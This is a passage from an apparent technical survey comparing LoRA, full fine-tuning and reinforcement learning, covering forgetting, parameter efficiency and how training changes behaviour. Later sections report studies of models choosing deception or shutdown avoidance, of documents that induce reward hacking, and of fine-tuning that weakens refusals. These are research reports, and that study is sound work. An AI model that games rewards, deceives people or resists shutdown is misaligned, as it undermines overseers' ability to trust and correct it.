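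The learning rate matters a great deal. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, and the ratio seemed closer to 15 in runs under about 100 steps. Thinking Machines Lab has no adequate theory of why. If a study uses the same rate for both methods, at least one is probably running at a poor setting. The emergency-department comparison in the first section used the same rate for both, so it was less fair than it looked.

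*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on two models of 400 million parameters, trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, repeating most settings with 15 random seeds. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. One of the models was an encoder, which reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. When the team used the same search to choose both methods' learning rates on the encoder, the lead disappeared, and the methods were equivalent within a margin set beforehand. The team didn't repeat the search on the next-token model, where the lead might have survived.

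The choice of which matrices get an adapter also affects learning. Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately and usually has most of the layer's parameters. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines Lab found that this slowed learning even when the number of trained parameters was about the same. Training 250 million parameters on attention did worse than training 240 million on the MLPs, and adapting both brought no further gain over adapting the MLPs alone. One possible reason is that the matrices with the most parameters contribute most to the gradient, so training that leaves them out starts off in a different direction from full fine-tuning.

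On 10,000 reasoning examples, increasing the batch size (the number of examples whose gradients are averaged before each update) also raised LoRA's loss more than that of full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help. This is probably because training a product of two matrices behaves differently from training one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference matters mainly to teams that use large ones to keep many GPUs busy.

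The two studies agree about continual pretraining but are harder to reconcile on SFT, where Biderman and colleagues needed a high rank for code. This may be partly because they measured different things. A slightly worse prediction barely changes the average loss over a dataset, but one wrong token can make a program fail its tests. A team that cares about such tasks should compare ranks by their results on those tasks.

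### Equal scores from different weights

Two models with the same test score can have quite different weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared such models using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions, each with a strength called its singular value. For each of the ten strongest directions in a trained matrix, they looked for the closest match among all the directions in the original matrix.

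They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a new direction's similarity to every original direction was below a chosen threshold, they called it an intruder dimension. In a large matrix, a direction can be a combination of the original ones and still have low similarity to each. For example, a direction that mixes 4,096 original directions equally has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each.

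Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruder dimensions, because it made small adjustments to directions that were already strong. LoRA produced many in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256. At rank 2,048, the LoRA mathematics model had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one.

The team then weakened the intruder dimensions in finished models. The loss on pretraining text fell considerably, while performance on the new task hardly changed. This is good evidence that the intruder dimensions caused much of LoRA's forgetting and contributed little to what it learned. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most runs, but with some choices of learning rate and α it forgot more, at nearly the same accuracy on the new task.

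Intruder dimensions also accumulated when the team trained a model on several tasks in turn, and LoRA models then tended to forget more of the earlier tasks. Our hospital might have this problem if it kept training one adapter on new material every year. Keeping a separate adapter for each purpose avoids it, if each starts from the original model.

These experiments all used supervised training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the embedding and output layers, which convert tokens into numbers and back, unchanged. The smaller movement isn't necessarily a disadvantage, since improving the reward may require only a small change.

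### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever a program marked its final answer correct. A rank-1 LoRA adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the results. LoRA also worked over a wider range of learning rates.

On a larger and harder set of problems, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves with the Qwen 3 8B base model. With both methods, answers grew longer as the models began to backtrack and check their work.

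Thinking Machines Lab had expected this result because of an argument about information, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The argument goes as follows:

1. Supervised text carries about one bit per token. A model's total loss on text it hasn't seen, measured in bits, is an upper limit on what it would have to absorb to memorise that text. For typical datasets, this comes to about one bit, or 0.69 nats, per token.
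2. A network can store about two bits per parameter. This figure comes from earlier experiments with synthetic facts.
3. In a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, the update is the gradient of the answer's log-probability multiplied by its advantage. The policy wrote the answer itself, so the text contains no news about which answers earn rewards. That information can enter only through the advantage, and a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit, however long the answer is.
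4. The run on the first set of problems used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. Its 320,000 answers supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, so it has room for about 6 million bits.

If the same 320,000 answers had been SFT examples of 500 tokens each, the limit would have been 160 million bits. In this argument, the difference between the objectives comes entirely from how much information each example can provide.

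### How well the premises hold up

The estimate for supervised text is deliberately high because it counts all the information a model needs to reproduce the text word for word. A model that only has to learn the order of headings in a discharge summary can ignore most of that information, so SFT may need a much smaller adapter than the estimate suggests. Supervised labels can also carry as little information as rewards. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, which may be why 207 trained numbers were enough for RoBERTa-Large to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing.

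Storage capacity is a weaker basis for the argument. The figure of two bits per parameter describes what a network can hold after very long training, and a real run may stop far earlier. It also doesn't account for changes that are simple to describe but have too high a rank for LoRA. Enough storage is necessary to match full fine-tuning, but experiments have to show whether LoRA does match it.

The limit on how much a model can learn from a reward holds for policy-gradient methods, but in practice most answers provide less information than the limit allows. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, the result of one attempt carries 0.47 bits on average. If it always fails, the result carries no information. A larger adapter can't help a model that almost never receives a reward. Kazakov and Javat trained the base versions of Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on very hard mathematics, and both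 models finished with scores of about 2% to 4% whichever adapter they used.

The limit depends on giving each answer one simple overall score. A score with 256 distinguishable levels could carry up to 8 bits, or about 2.6 million bits across 320,000 answers. Marking ten separate steps in each answer as right or wrong would give up to 3.2 million bits. Either total would still fit in a rank-1 adapter.

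Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* notes that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per answer, regardless of its length, so the model learns that an answer was wrong but not where. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model instead scores each token the student writes. If the 320,000 answers had 1,000 tokens each and every score carried one bit, the total would be 320 million bits, more than 50 times what the rank-1 adapter could store. The true amount would be far lower because a teacher and a student agree about most tokens.

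The teacher can be the same model as the student. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model writes short notes on what went wrong in an attempt, then uses those notes in its prompt to score new attempts token by token. Qwen3-8B trained this way reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. We can't tell from the count of bits alone whether a rank-1 adapter would be large enough for such training.

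Thinking Machines Lab extended the argument to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Its training used 5.3 million answers, so the rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits of information if each carried no more than one bit. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result, but this has not been confirmed.

### Thirteen trained parameters

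Even at rank 1, LoRA trains a full column and a full row for every matrix it adapts, which is why it can't go below about 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got around this with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V contain the strongest directions of the original matrix W and their strengths, and each P is a small matrix of fixed random numbers. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which control how the existing directions combine. The main experiments used the two strongest directions of each matrix. Many matrices can share the same trained numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one.

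Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K word problems. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and SFT only 84%. They tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and averaged over three random seeds.

Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits. The run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four answers to each problem every time, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The model evidently needed to retain only a tiny fraction of that. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

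The paper's explanation for the weaker SFT result is that an example answer doesn't indicate which of its features matter. SFT trains the model to reproduce the wording along with the reasoning, and 13 parameters can't hold both. A reward favours whatever the correct answers have in common. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the source of the answers as well as the objective. SFT used examples from the dataset, while reinforcement learning used the model's own answers. Running SFT on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from the objective.

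The size of the gain is also uncertain. In another set of results, the same paper lists the model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training, a figure taken from earlier work, and at 91.8% after training 13 parameters. If 88.2% is the fairer baseline, training added less than 4 points, and much of the 15-point rise may come from how the questions or answers were formatted.

Harder tests better show what such small updates can do. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 40.3% before fine-tuning, 53.2% with 196 trained parameters, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 196 parameters therefore achieved 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. But for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a related model that started at 37.2%, training 196 parameters achieved only 29% of that improvement, and training about 100,000 achieved 80%.

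Another doubt is that the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. In that case, the 13 trained parameters may mostly have made the model more likely to use solutions it had already seen. Llama models responded less to such small updates. One reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters but barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance, though differences in model design could also contribute to this gap.

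Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main reinforcement learning experiments because Qwen's developers had included training data that improves performance in mathematics. Its rank-1 result is therefore less open to this objection and is the safer guide for other fields.

### Failures under reinforcement learning

Yin and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning at rank 1. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning averaged 44.9% on mathematics and LoRA at rank 32 averaged 42.5%. At rank 1, LoRA scored 40.5%, the same as the model before this training. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trained parameters.

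The learning rate is a simpler explanation. The experiments never used a higher rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. If LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher, the adapters may have learned very little. Several of the tests also contained only 30 or 40 problems, so a two-point difference in the average is not very reliable.

The collapse that Kazakov and Javat saw is more puzzling because it happened to the larger adapters, so a shortage of parameters can't explain it. On their hard mathematics problems, LoRA scored 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4 but only 4.7% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning with the same random seed scored 77.3%.

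They tested whether noisy updates caused the collapse. Larger batches should reduce the noise, but when they doubled the batch size from 64 to 128, rank 64 collapsed as well, from 73.1% to 8.7%. A second seed gave nearly the same figures. Larger batches also meant fewer updates, since each run made only one pass over the data, but this can't fully explain the collapse, because another kind of adapter still reached 65.8% with a batch size of 256 and 168 updates. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of 8 raised the score at rank 256 only from 2.3% to 6.6%.

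Kazakov and Javat called the collapse irrecoverable in the abstract they presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and attributed it to degenerate ways of earning the reward. In their fuller paper from November, they more cautiously attribute it to the whole combination of rank, batch size, learning-rate schedule and length of training. They used the same learning rate for all ranks and acknowledge that tuning it for each rank could move the point of collapse. Thinking Machines Lab tuned it for each rank and saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model.

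They also started from base models, without any SFT, so the same limits may not apply to a model that already follows instructions. Still, higher ranks didn't improve the score even where training worked. For reinforcement learning, it makes sense to start with a low rank and raise it only if doing so improves the results.

There is some evidence that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on other tasks. When Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen 3 8B on logic puzzles, the model solved 11.8% of a separate test set with LoRA at rank 8 and 19.1% with full fine-tuning. They used only one seed and again used the same recipe for both methods, so the result is a reason to test LoRA on harder tasks, but not yet to avoid it.

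### From checkable answers to human preferences

The TinyLoRA experiments, the rank collapse experiments, and the reinforcement learning runs at Thinking Machines Lab all used answers that a program could check. None used a reward model trained on human preferences, so they are direct evidence about RLVR but only indirect evidence about RLHF.

There is little direct evidence on how well small updates work in RLHF, although researchers do use LoRA for it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses rank-256 adapters for the SFT model, the reward model and the policy. The stated reason is that, based on earlier work, adapters of this size are expected to be representative of full fine-tuning, but the paper doesn't test this.

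The results in *Judging the Judges* (2026), from training with rewards from AI judges that apply rubrics, are a reason for caution. This training is closer to RLHF than a mathematics test is, because the score is a judgement. On 1,000 test prompts, full fine-tuning scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 with three reward set-ups, while LoRA at rank 32 scored 0.295 with all three.

*Judging the Judges* suggests that the adapter's capacity was the limit, but the count of bits makes that unlikely at rank 32. The three scores could just as well be identical because a low learning rate or too few steps kept the adapters close to the starting model. LoRA's answers were also two to four times shorter, which may have lowered its scores on rubrics that reward completeness. Whatever the cause, a team that compared reward set-ups using only LoRA would have wrongly concluded that they were equally good.

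The information argument carries over fairly well. A reward model usually gives one score to a complete answer, so each answer provides few bits even though the score is a decimal number. The human judgements used to train the reward model also set a limit. A full ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts contained no more than about 610,000 bits about the labellers' preferences. PPO can't learn more than that about those preferences, however many answers it samples, but it can keep learning the reward model's mistakes.

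LoRA may help limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that the policy moved further at higher ranks. They also proved that, for a simplified one-layer network, the KL divergence has an upper limit that grows with the rank. In their short runs with LoRA, removing the KL penalty did not reduce accuracy, and it made training faster because training no longer required computing the reference model's probabilities.

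Dropping the KL penalty in RLHF for this reason would be risky, because Rottman and colleagues tested reasoning tasks, and a learned reward gives the policy more mistakes to exploit. A small adapter is not necessarily safe either, since TinyLoRA noticeably changed a model's answers with only 13 parameters. The hospital should measure the KL divergence directly, whatever rank it uses.

The argument about rewards does not cover DPO, which the hospital might try first, because other models may have written the answers in its preference pairs. The policy can learn things from that text that it could not learn from its own answers, so it is safer to count the tokens, as for SFT. If the hospital collects 2,000 pairs of 400-token summaries, it has 1.6 million tokens. A rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has more than 40 million parameters, which is ample room for them.

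## What each method teaches a model and what it makes it forget

People who train language models often follow the rule that continual pretraining sets what a model knows and later training sets how it responds. The survey by Chen and colleagues assigns roles to its training stages in much the same way. If the rule held strictly, the hospital could teach clinical knowledge with documents and its house rules with SFT and RLHF, without either kind of training disturbing the other.

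The rule combines four claims:

1. Documents teach facts better than example answers do.
2. Documents don't change how a model behaves.
3. SFT and RLHF don't damage what a model knows.
4. SFT and RLHF bring out abilities that the model already has and add no new ones.

The claim about facts holds up fairly well. Experiments contradict the claims that training on documents doesn't change behaviour and that later training doesn't change knowledge. Researchers still disagree about abilities.

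### Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

The hospital's example answers may mention drugs that were absent from the model's earlier training data. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports the standard experiment on such examples. It used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and questions such as where a certain town is.

The researchers first tested which facts the model knew. They put each question to it in ten different prompts, and for each prompt collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. Then they fine-tuned the model on question-and-answer pairs, keeping the number of pairs fixed and varying the share of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model could answer them only from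 its pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy was usually best after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known pairs and few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown pairs made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned every pair, and its accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the data contained. A simple formula described the pattern well:

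accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown pairs that the model has learned, as shares of the whole dataset. Take a dataset that is half known and half unknown. When the model has learned all the known pairs and a tenth of the unknown ones, the formula gives 40.1%. When it has learned everything, the formula gives 36.4%.

The damage was worst in a model trained only on unknown facts. On questions the base model had reliably answered correctly, this model scored 95.6% at its best point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping early or filtering out the unknown facts. Both remedies work by not teaching the new facts, so they don't help a team that wants the model to learn them.

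Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They measured forgetting on a separate set of facts that the model had known before training. These are the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts retained |
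|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT on all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT on the feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| SFT on the attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| SFT on all weights, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT | about 91% |
| SFT on all weights, with no new facts in the data | none to learn | 95.8% |

Self-distillation trains the model for one pass on known facts, freezes a copy, and then penalizes KL divergence from the copy's predictions while the model learns new facts. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2. Methods that limit changes to the weights instead of the predictions, including LoRA, reduced forgetting much less, and the model retained 78% to 84% of the old facts.

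The forgetting has at least three possible causes. SFT might teach a general habit of answering without any basis, the model might run out of room, or new facts might interfere with similar facts it has already stored. To test these, Kaplan and colleagues trained on invented facts, some about things with realistic names and others about things labelled with random strings. A million facts about the random strings caused almost no forgetting, while facts about realistic names caused more as their number grew. A habit of guessing or a lack of room should have caused forgetting in both cases, so interference is the best explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions a related finding that after a model learns new facts, their answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Interference is a problem for the hospital because new drugs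 tend to have names similar to those of old ones.

SFT can teach facts, since the Qwen model learned nearly 95% of them, but it also degrades related knowledge. Neither experiment taught the same facts through documents, so we can't tell whether continual pretraining would have degraded it less.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash to turn written planning problems into programs that solve them. On one benchmark, the original model scored 34.26%, the model after SFT alone scored 48.73%, and the model after continual pretraining followed by SFT with the same data and settings scored 59.39%. The documents used in continual pretraining therefore added something that the example answers had not. But the team didn't test whether extra SFT with the same amount of computation would help as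 much, so part of the gain may come from more training overall.

### Documents that change a model's conduct

Documents can change how a model behaves even if they contain no instructions or conversations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The team then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an action the developers would want from an AI assistant and a misaligned one, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

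| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary mixture plus documents about bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary mixture plus documents about good conduct | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover and persisted after SFT and DPO. Given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on the good documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mixture. Oddly, the model trained on the bad documents also did better than the ordinary one after SFT and DPO.

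Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch, but adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, which is much closer to continual pretraining, gave most of the benefit. The test is a more serious limitation, because choosing between two written options is easier than behaving well over a long task.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports a similar result from preliminary experiments at Anthropic. Training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, without showing how, could raise or lower the amount of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Training documents can also influence a model's behaviour by accident. In a passage quoted in mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment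 from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Anthropic's researchers say they saw evidence that published papers on alignment had influenced their model's behaviour in some tests.

It is less clear that documents teach conduct better than example answers do. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares the two formats for teaching compassion towards animals. The documents provided 5.12 million relevant tokens and the question-and-answer pairs only about 0.19 million, because the loss counted only the short answers in the pairs. Since the documents provided about 27 times as many relevant tokens, the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount of text.

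Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the limits of the effect. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of seven rules or choose the cheapest crew. They continued the pretraining of GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples that didn't reveal which policy was right, because both led to the same choice. When the two policies conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time.

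Documents helped less with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. When the examples covered only five of the seven rules, the model trained on the documents followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

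The effect of the charter documents also depended on the kind of training that followed. In another Gemma model, they raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Documents therefore seem to set a model's default behaviour, which matters most where later training doesn't specify what the model should do. If doctors often guessed missing doses in old letters, continual pretraining on those letters could teach the model to guess too, which the hospital wants to prevent. Removing such letters from the corpus would be easier than training the habit away afterwards.

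### The alignment tax

RLHF can also damage knowledge and skills unrelated to the preferences it teaches. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO, its scores fell below GPT-3's on four public tests: SQuAD (answering questions about a passage), DROP (the same, but often with counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description) and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax" because making the model more helpful had reduced some of its other abilities.

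Their remedy was to add pretraining text to the RLHF run. The full objective was to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γE[log π(x)].

The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. In the second part, x is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(x) is its log-probability under the policy. Maximising this log-probability is the same as minimising the next-token loss. The constant γ sets the weight of the second part.

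Suppose an update would raise the first part of the objective by 0.05 but lower the average log-probability of the old text by 0.02. With γ = 1, the total still rises by 0.03, so training favours the update, but with γ = 3 the total falls by 0.01, so training discourages it.

Mixing pretraining gradients into RLHF worked better than a larger KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues found a value of γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, that reversed the drops in SQuAD and DROP scores while hardly lowering the reward. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored either score. Measuring the KL penalty from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results.

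A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, more than 96% of which were in English. If the policy gets worse at French but still answers those prompts much as before, the penalty hardly changes. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. Marek and colleagues had more success with a KL penalty measured on pretraining-like passages, so the choice of text may matter more than the size of the penalty.

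Even with the remedy, the final InstructGPT models still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, on a later version of SQuAD and in translation, though they did better on HellaSwag. We can't attribute the whole loss to reinforcement learning, because the comparison is with GPT-3, and SFT had already changed the model before reinforcement learning began.

InstructGPT's final run is hard to classify because it combined RLHF with next-token training. Part of each update came from a learned reward on the model's own answers, and part came from the ordinary loss on existing documents. Those documents were old, so they served as replay and added no new knowledge. If the hospital used the same formula with new clinical papers, its run would be both RLHF and continual pretraining in the full sense.

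### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Despite the alignment tax, reinforcement learning usually makes a model forget less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They used both SFT and GRPO, without a KL penalty, tried dozens of settings for each, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO models improved on the new task with little change in their benchmark scores. The SFT models also improved, but only with a large drop in those scores.

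Of the measures tested, KL divergence best predicted forgetting. It compares the trained model's predictions with the original model's on prompts from the new task, so calculating it requires no old data. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models and 96% in a toy network that sorted images of digits into odd and even. In the toy network, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%.

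To see why reinforcement learning and SFT change a model by different amounts, suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 60% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 30%. Reinforcement learning rewards both styles, so the model can reach full accuracy while keeping the same ratio between them, at about 86% A and 14% B. The KL divergence from the old model is then −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. If the SFT examples all use style B, the model also reaches full accuracy, but it has to move to B entirely, and the divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

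On this account, how much a model forgets depends more on the answers it is trained on than on the algorithm. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, rewarding correct answers without penalising wrong ones worked about as well as GRPO, so reinforcement learning's advantage doesn't come from the penalties.

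In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of their tests. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused a lot of forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. That would cost the hospital much less than generating answers at every step.

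Other researchers doubt that on-policy text is the cause. Most comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning change several things at once, including the objective and the amount of feedback. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, used distillation to change one thing at a time. Either the teacher model or the student wrote the text, and the teacher provided its probabilities for every next token. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the student's average on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, but at 0.00005 it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Changing who wrote the text made little difference by comparison, and the student often forgot slightly less when the teacher wrote it.

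This is good evidence that some reported advantages of on-policy training come from the learning rate. It doesn't refute the earlier results, because Shenfeld and colleagues had compared many settings, and Chen, Razin and colleagues found that SFT at a low learning rate caused less forgetting but also scored lower on the new task. Distillation also changes the model less than ordinary SFT does, because the teacher's probabilities allow for several good next words, while an example answer contains only one.

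How much a model forgets also depends on how well the examples match it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. On GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, the fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning. If the hospital takes its example summaries from another model, one from the same family as its own is probably safer.

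KL divergence may not fully explain forgetting either. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The change in the model's outputs also didn't fully predict what it forgot.

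Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. RLHF can still cause forgetting, as it did in InstructGPT, even though the policy trains on its own text with a KL penalty. A learned reward covers a wide range of prompts and favours changes in tone, length and content together, so it may well move a model further than a mathematics reward.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

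The dispute about abilities turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability m on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − m)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 40%. But if it gets 64 attempts at each problem and needs only one success, its average score falls from about 84% to 50%, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

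*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, in which models trained by reinforcement learning did no better than their base models when both had many attempts. These results suggest that the training made existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* supports this with a simplified theoretical model, in which reinforcement learning strengthens every successful strategy that the base model already has, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in its training examples.

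It is hard to say what a model "already has", though, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. If it would use a strategy once in a million answers, a training run of 320,000 answers would include that strategy 0.32 times on average, so training would probably never reward it. But suppose a solution needs two steps, and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems first makes one step reliable, the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, which gives training more successes to reinforce. Whether the result is a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition.

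Shen and colleagues attribute some of the narrowing to ordinary forgetting, which adds a reason to doubt that it is a fixed limit. When every sampled answer to a problem is correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so that problem no longer affects the weights. The model keeps changing as it learns other problems and can forget the solution.

To test this, they saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT. They trained one model on the answers in the order the original run produced them, and another on the same answers shuffled. On programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the ordered answers gained 41.8 points when each problem was scored at its best point in training, but it had lost 12.4 of those points by the end. With shuffled answers it gained 37.5 and lost 4.3, so it finished ahead, at 57.0% against 53.2%. Its pass@64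 was also higher, at 77.6% against 71.2%. The model trained on ordered answers lost more in all six combinations of model and task, though it still finished ahead in two.

A real training run can replay a model's earlier successful answers, although it can't shuffle answers the model hasn't produced yet. When Shen and colleagues added replay to GRPO, the models forgot less and could solve more problems when given many attempts, with equal or better accuracy on a single attempt. Part of the narrowing that others observed may therefore come from the training recipe.

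InstructGPT supports the idea that later training brings out abilities from pretraining. Its fine-tuning data contained very little code and few languages other than English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model followed instructions in French and answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3. It had probably learned French and code in pretraining, and RLHF taught it to use them on request.

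As a simple check, the hospital could have the model write 64 summaries of the same difficult record and ask a clinician whether any are good. If one or two are, reinforcement learning can make such summaries more common. If none are, the hospital should first try training on better examples or more clinical text.

### How later training weakens refusals

A model's refusals also come from training, so further training can weaken them. RLHF doesn't teach refusals unless labellers prefer them in the comparisons. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers put helpfulness first during training, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, was far more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text.

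Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately harmful examples. On their test of harmful requests, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The examples trained the model to answer and contained almost nothing to preserve its refusals.

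In the trading-ship experiment, a small amount of contrary data changed a model's trained behaviour. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that clearly favoured profit, and the rate at which the model followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. Replacing 2% of the profit-seeking model's examples with charter examples cut its rate of profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. This needn't contradict the lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found. Their later training dealt mostly with harmful requests from users and included little about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power, so little of it was likely to undo the effect.

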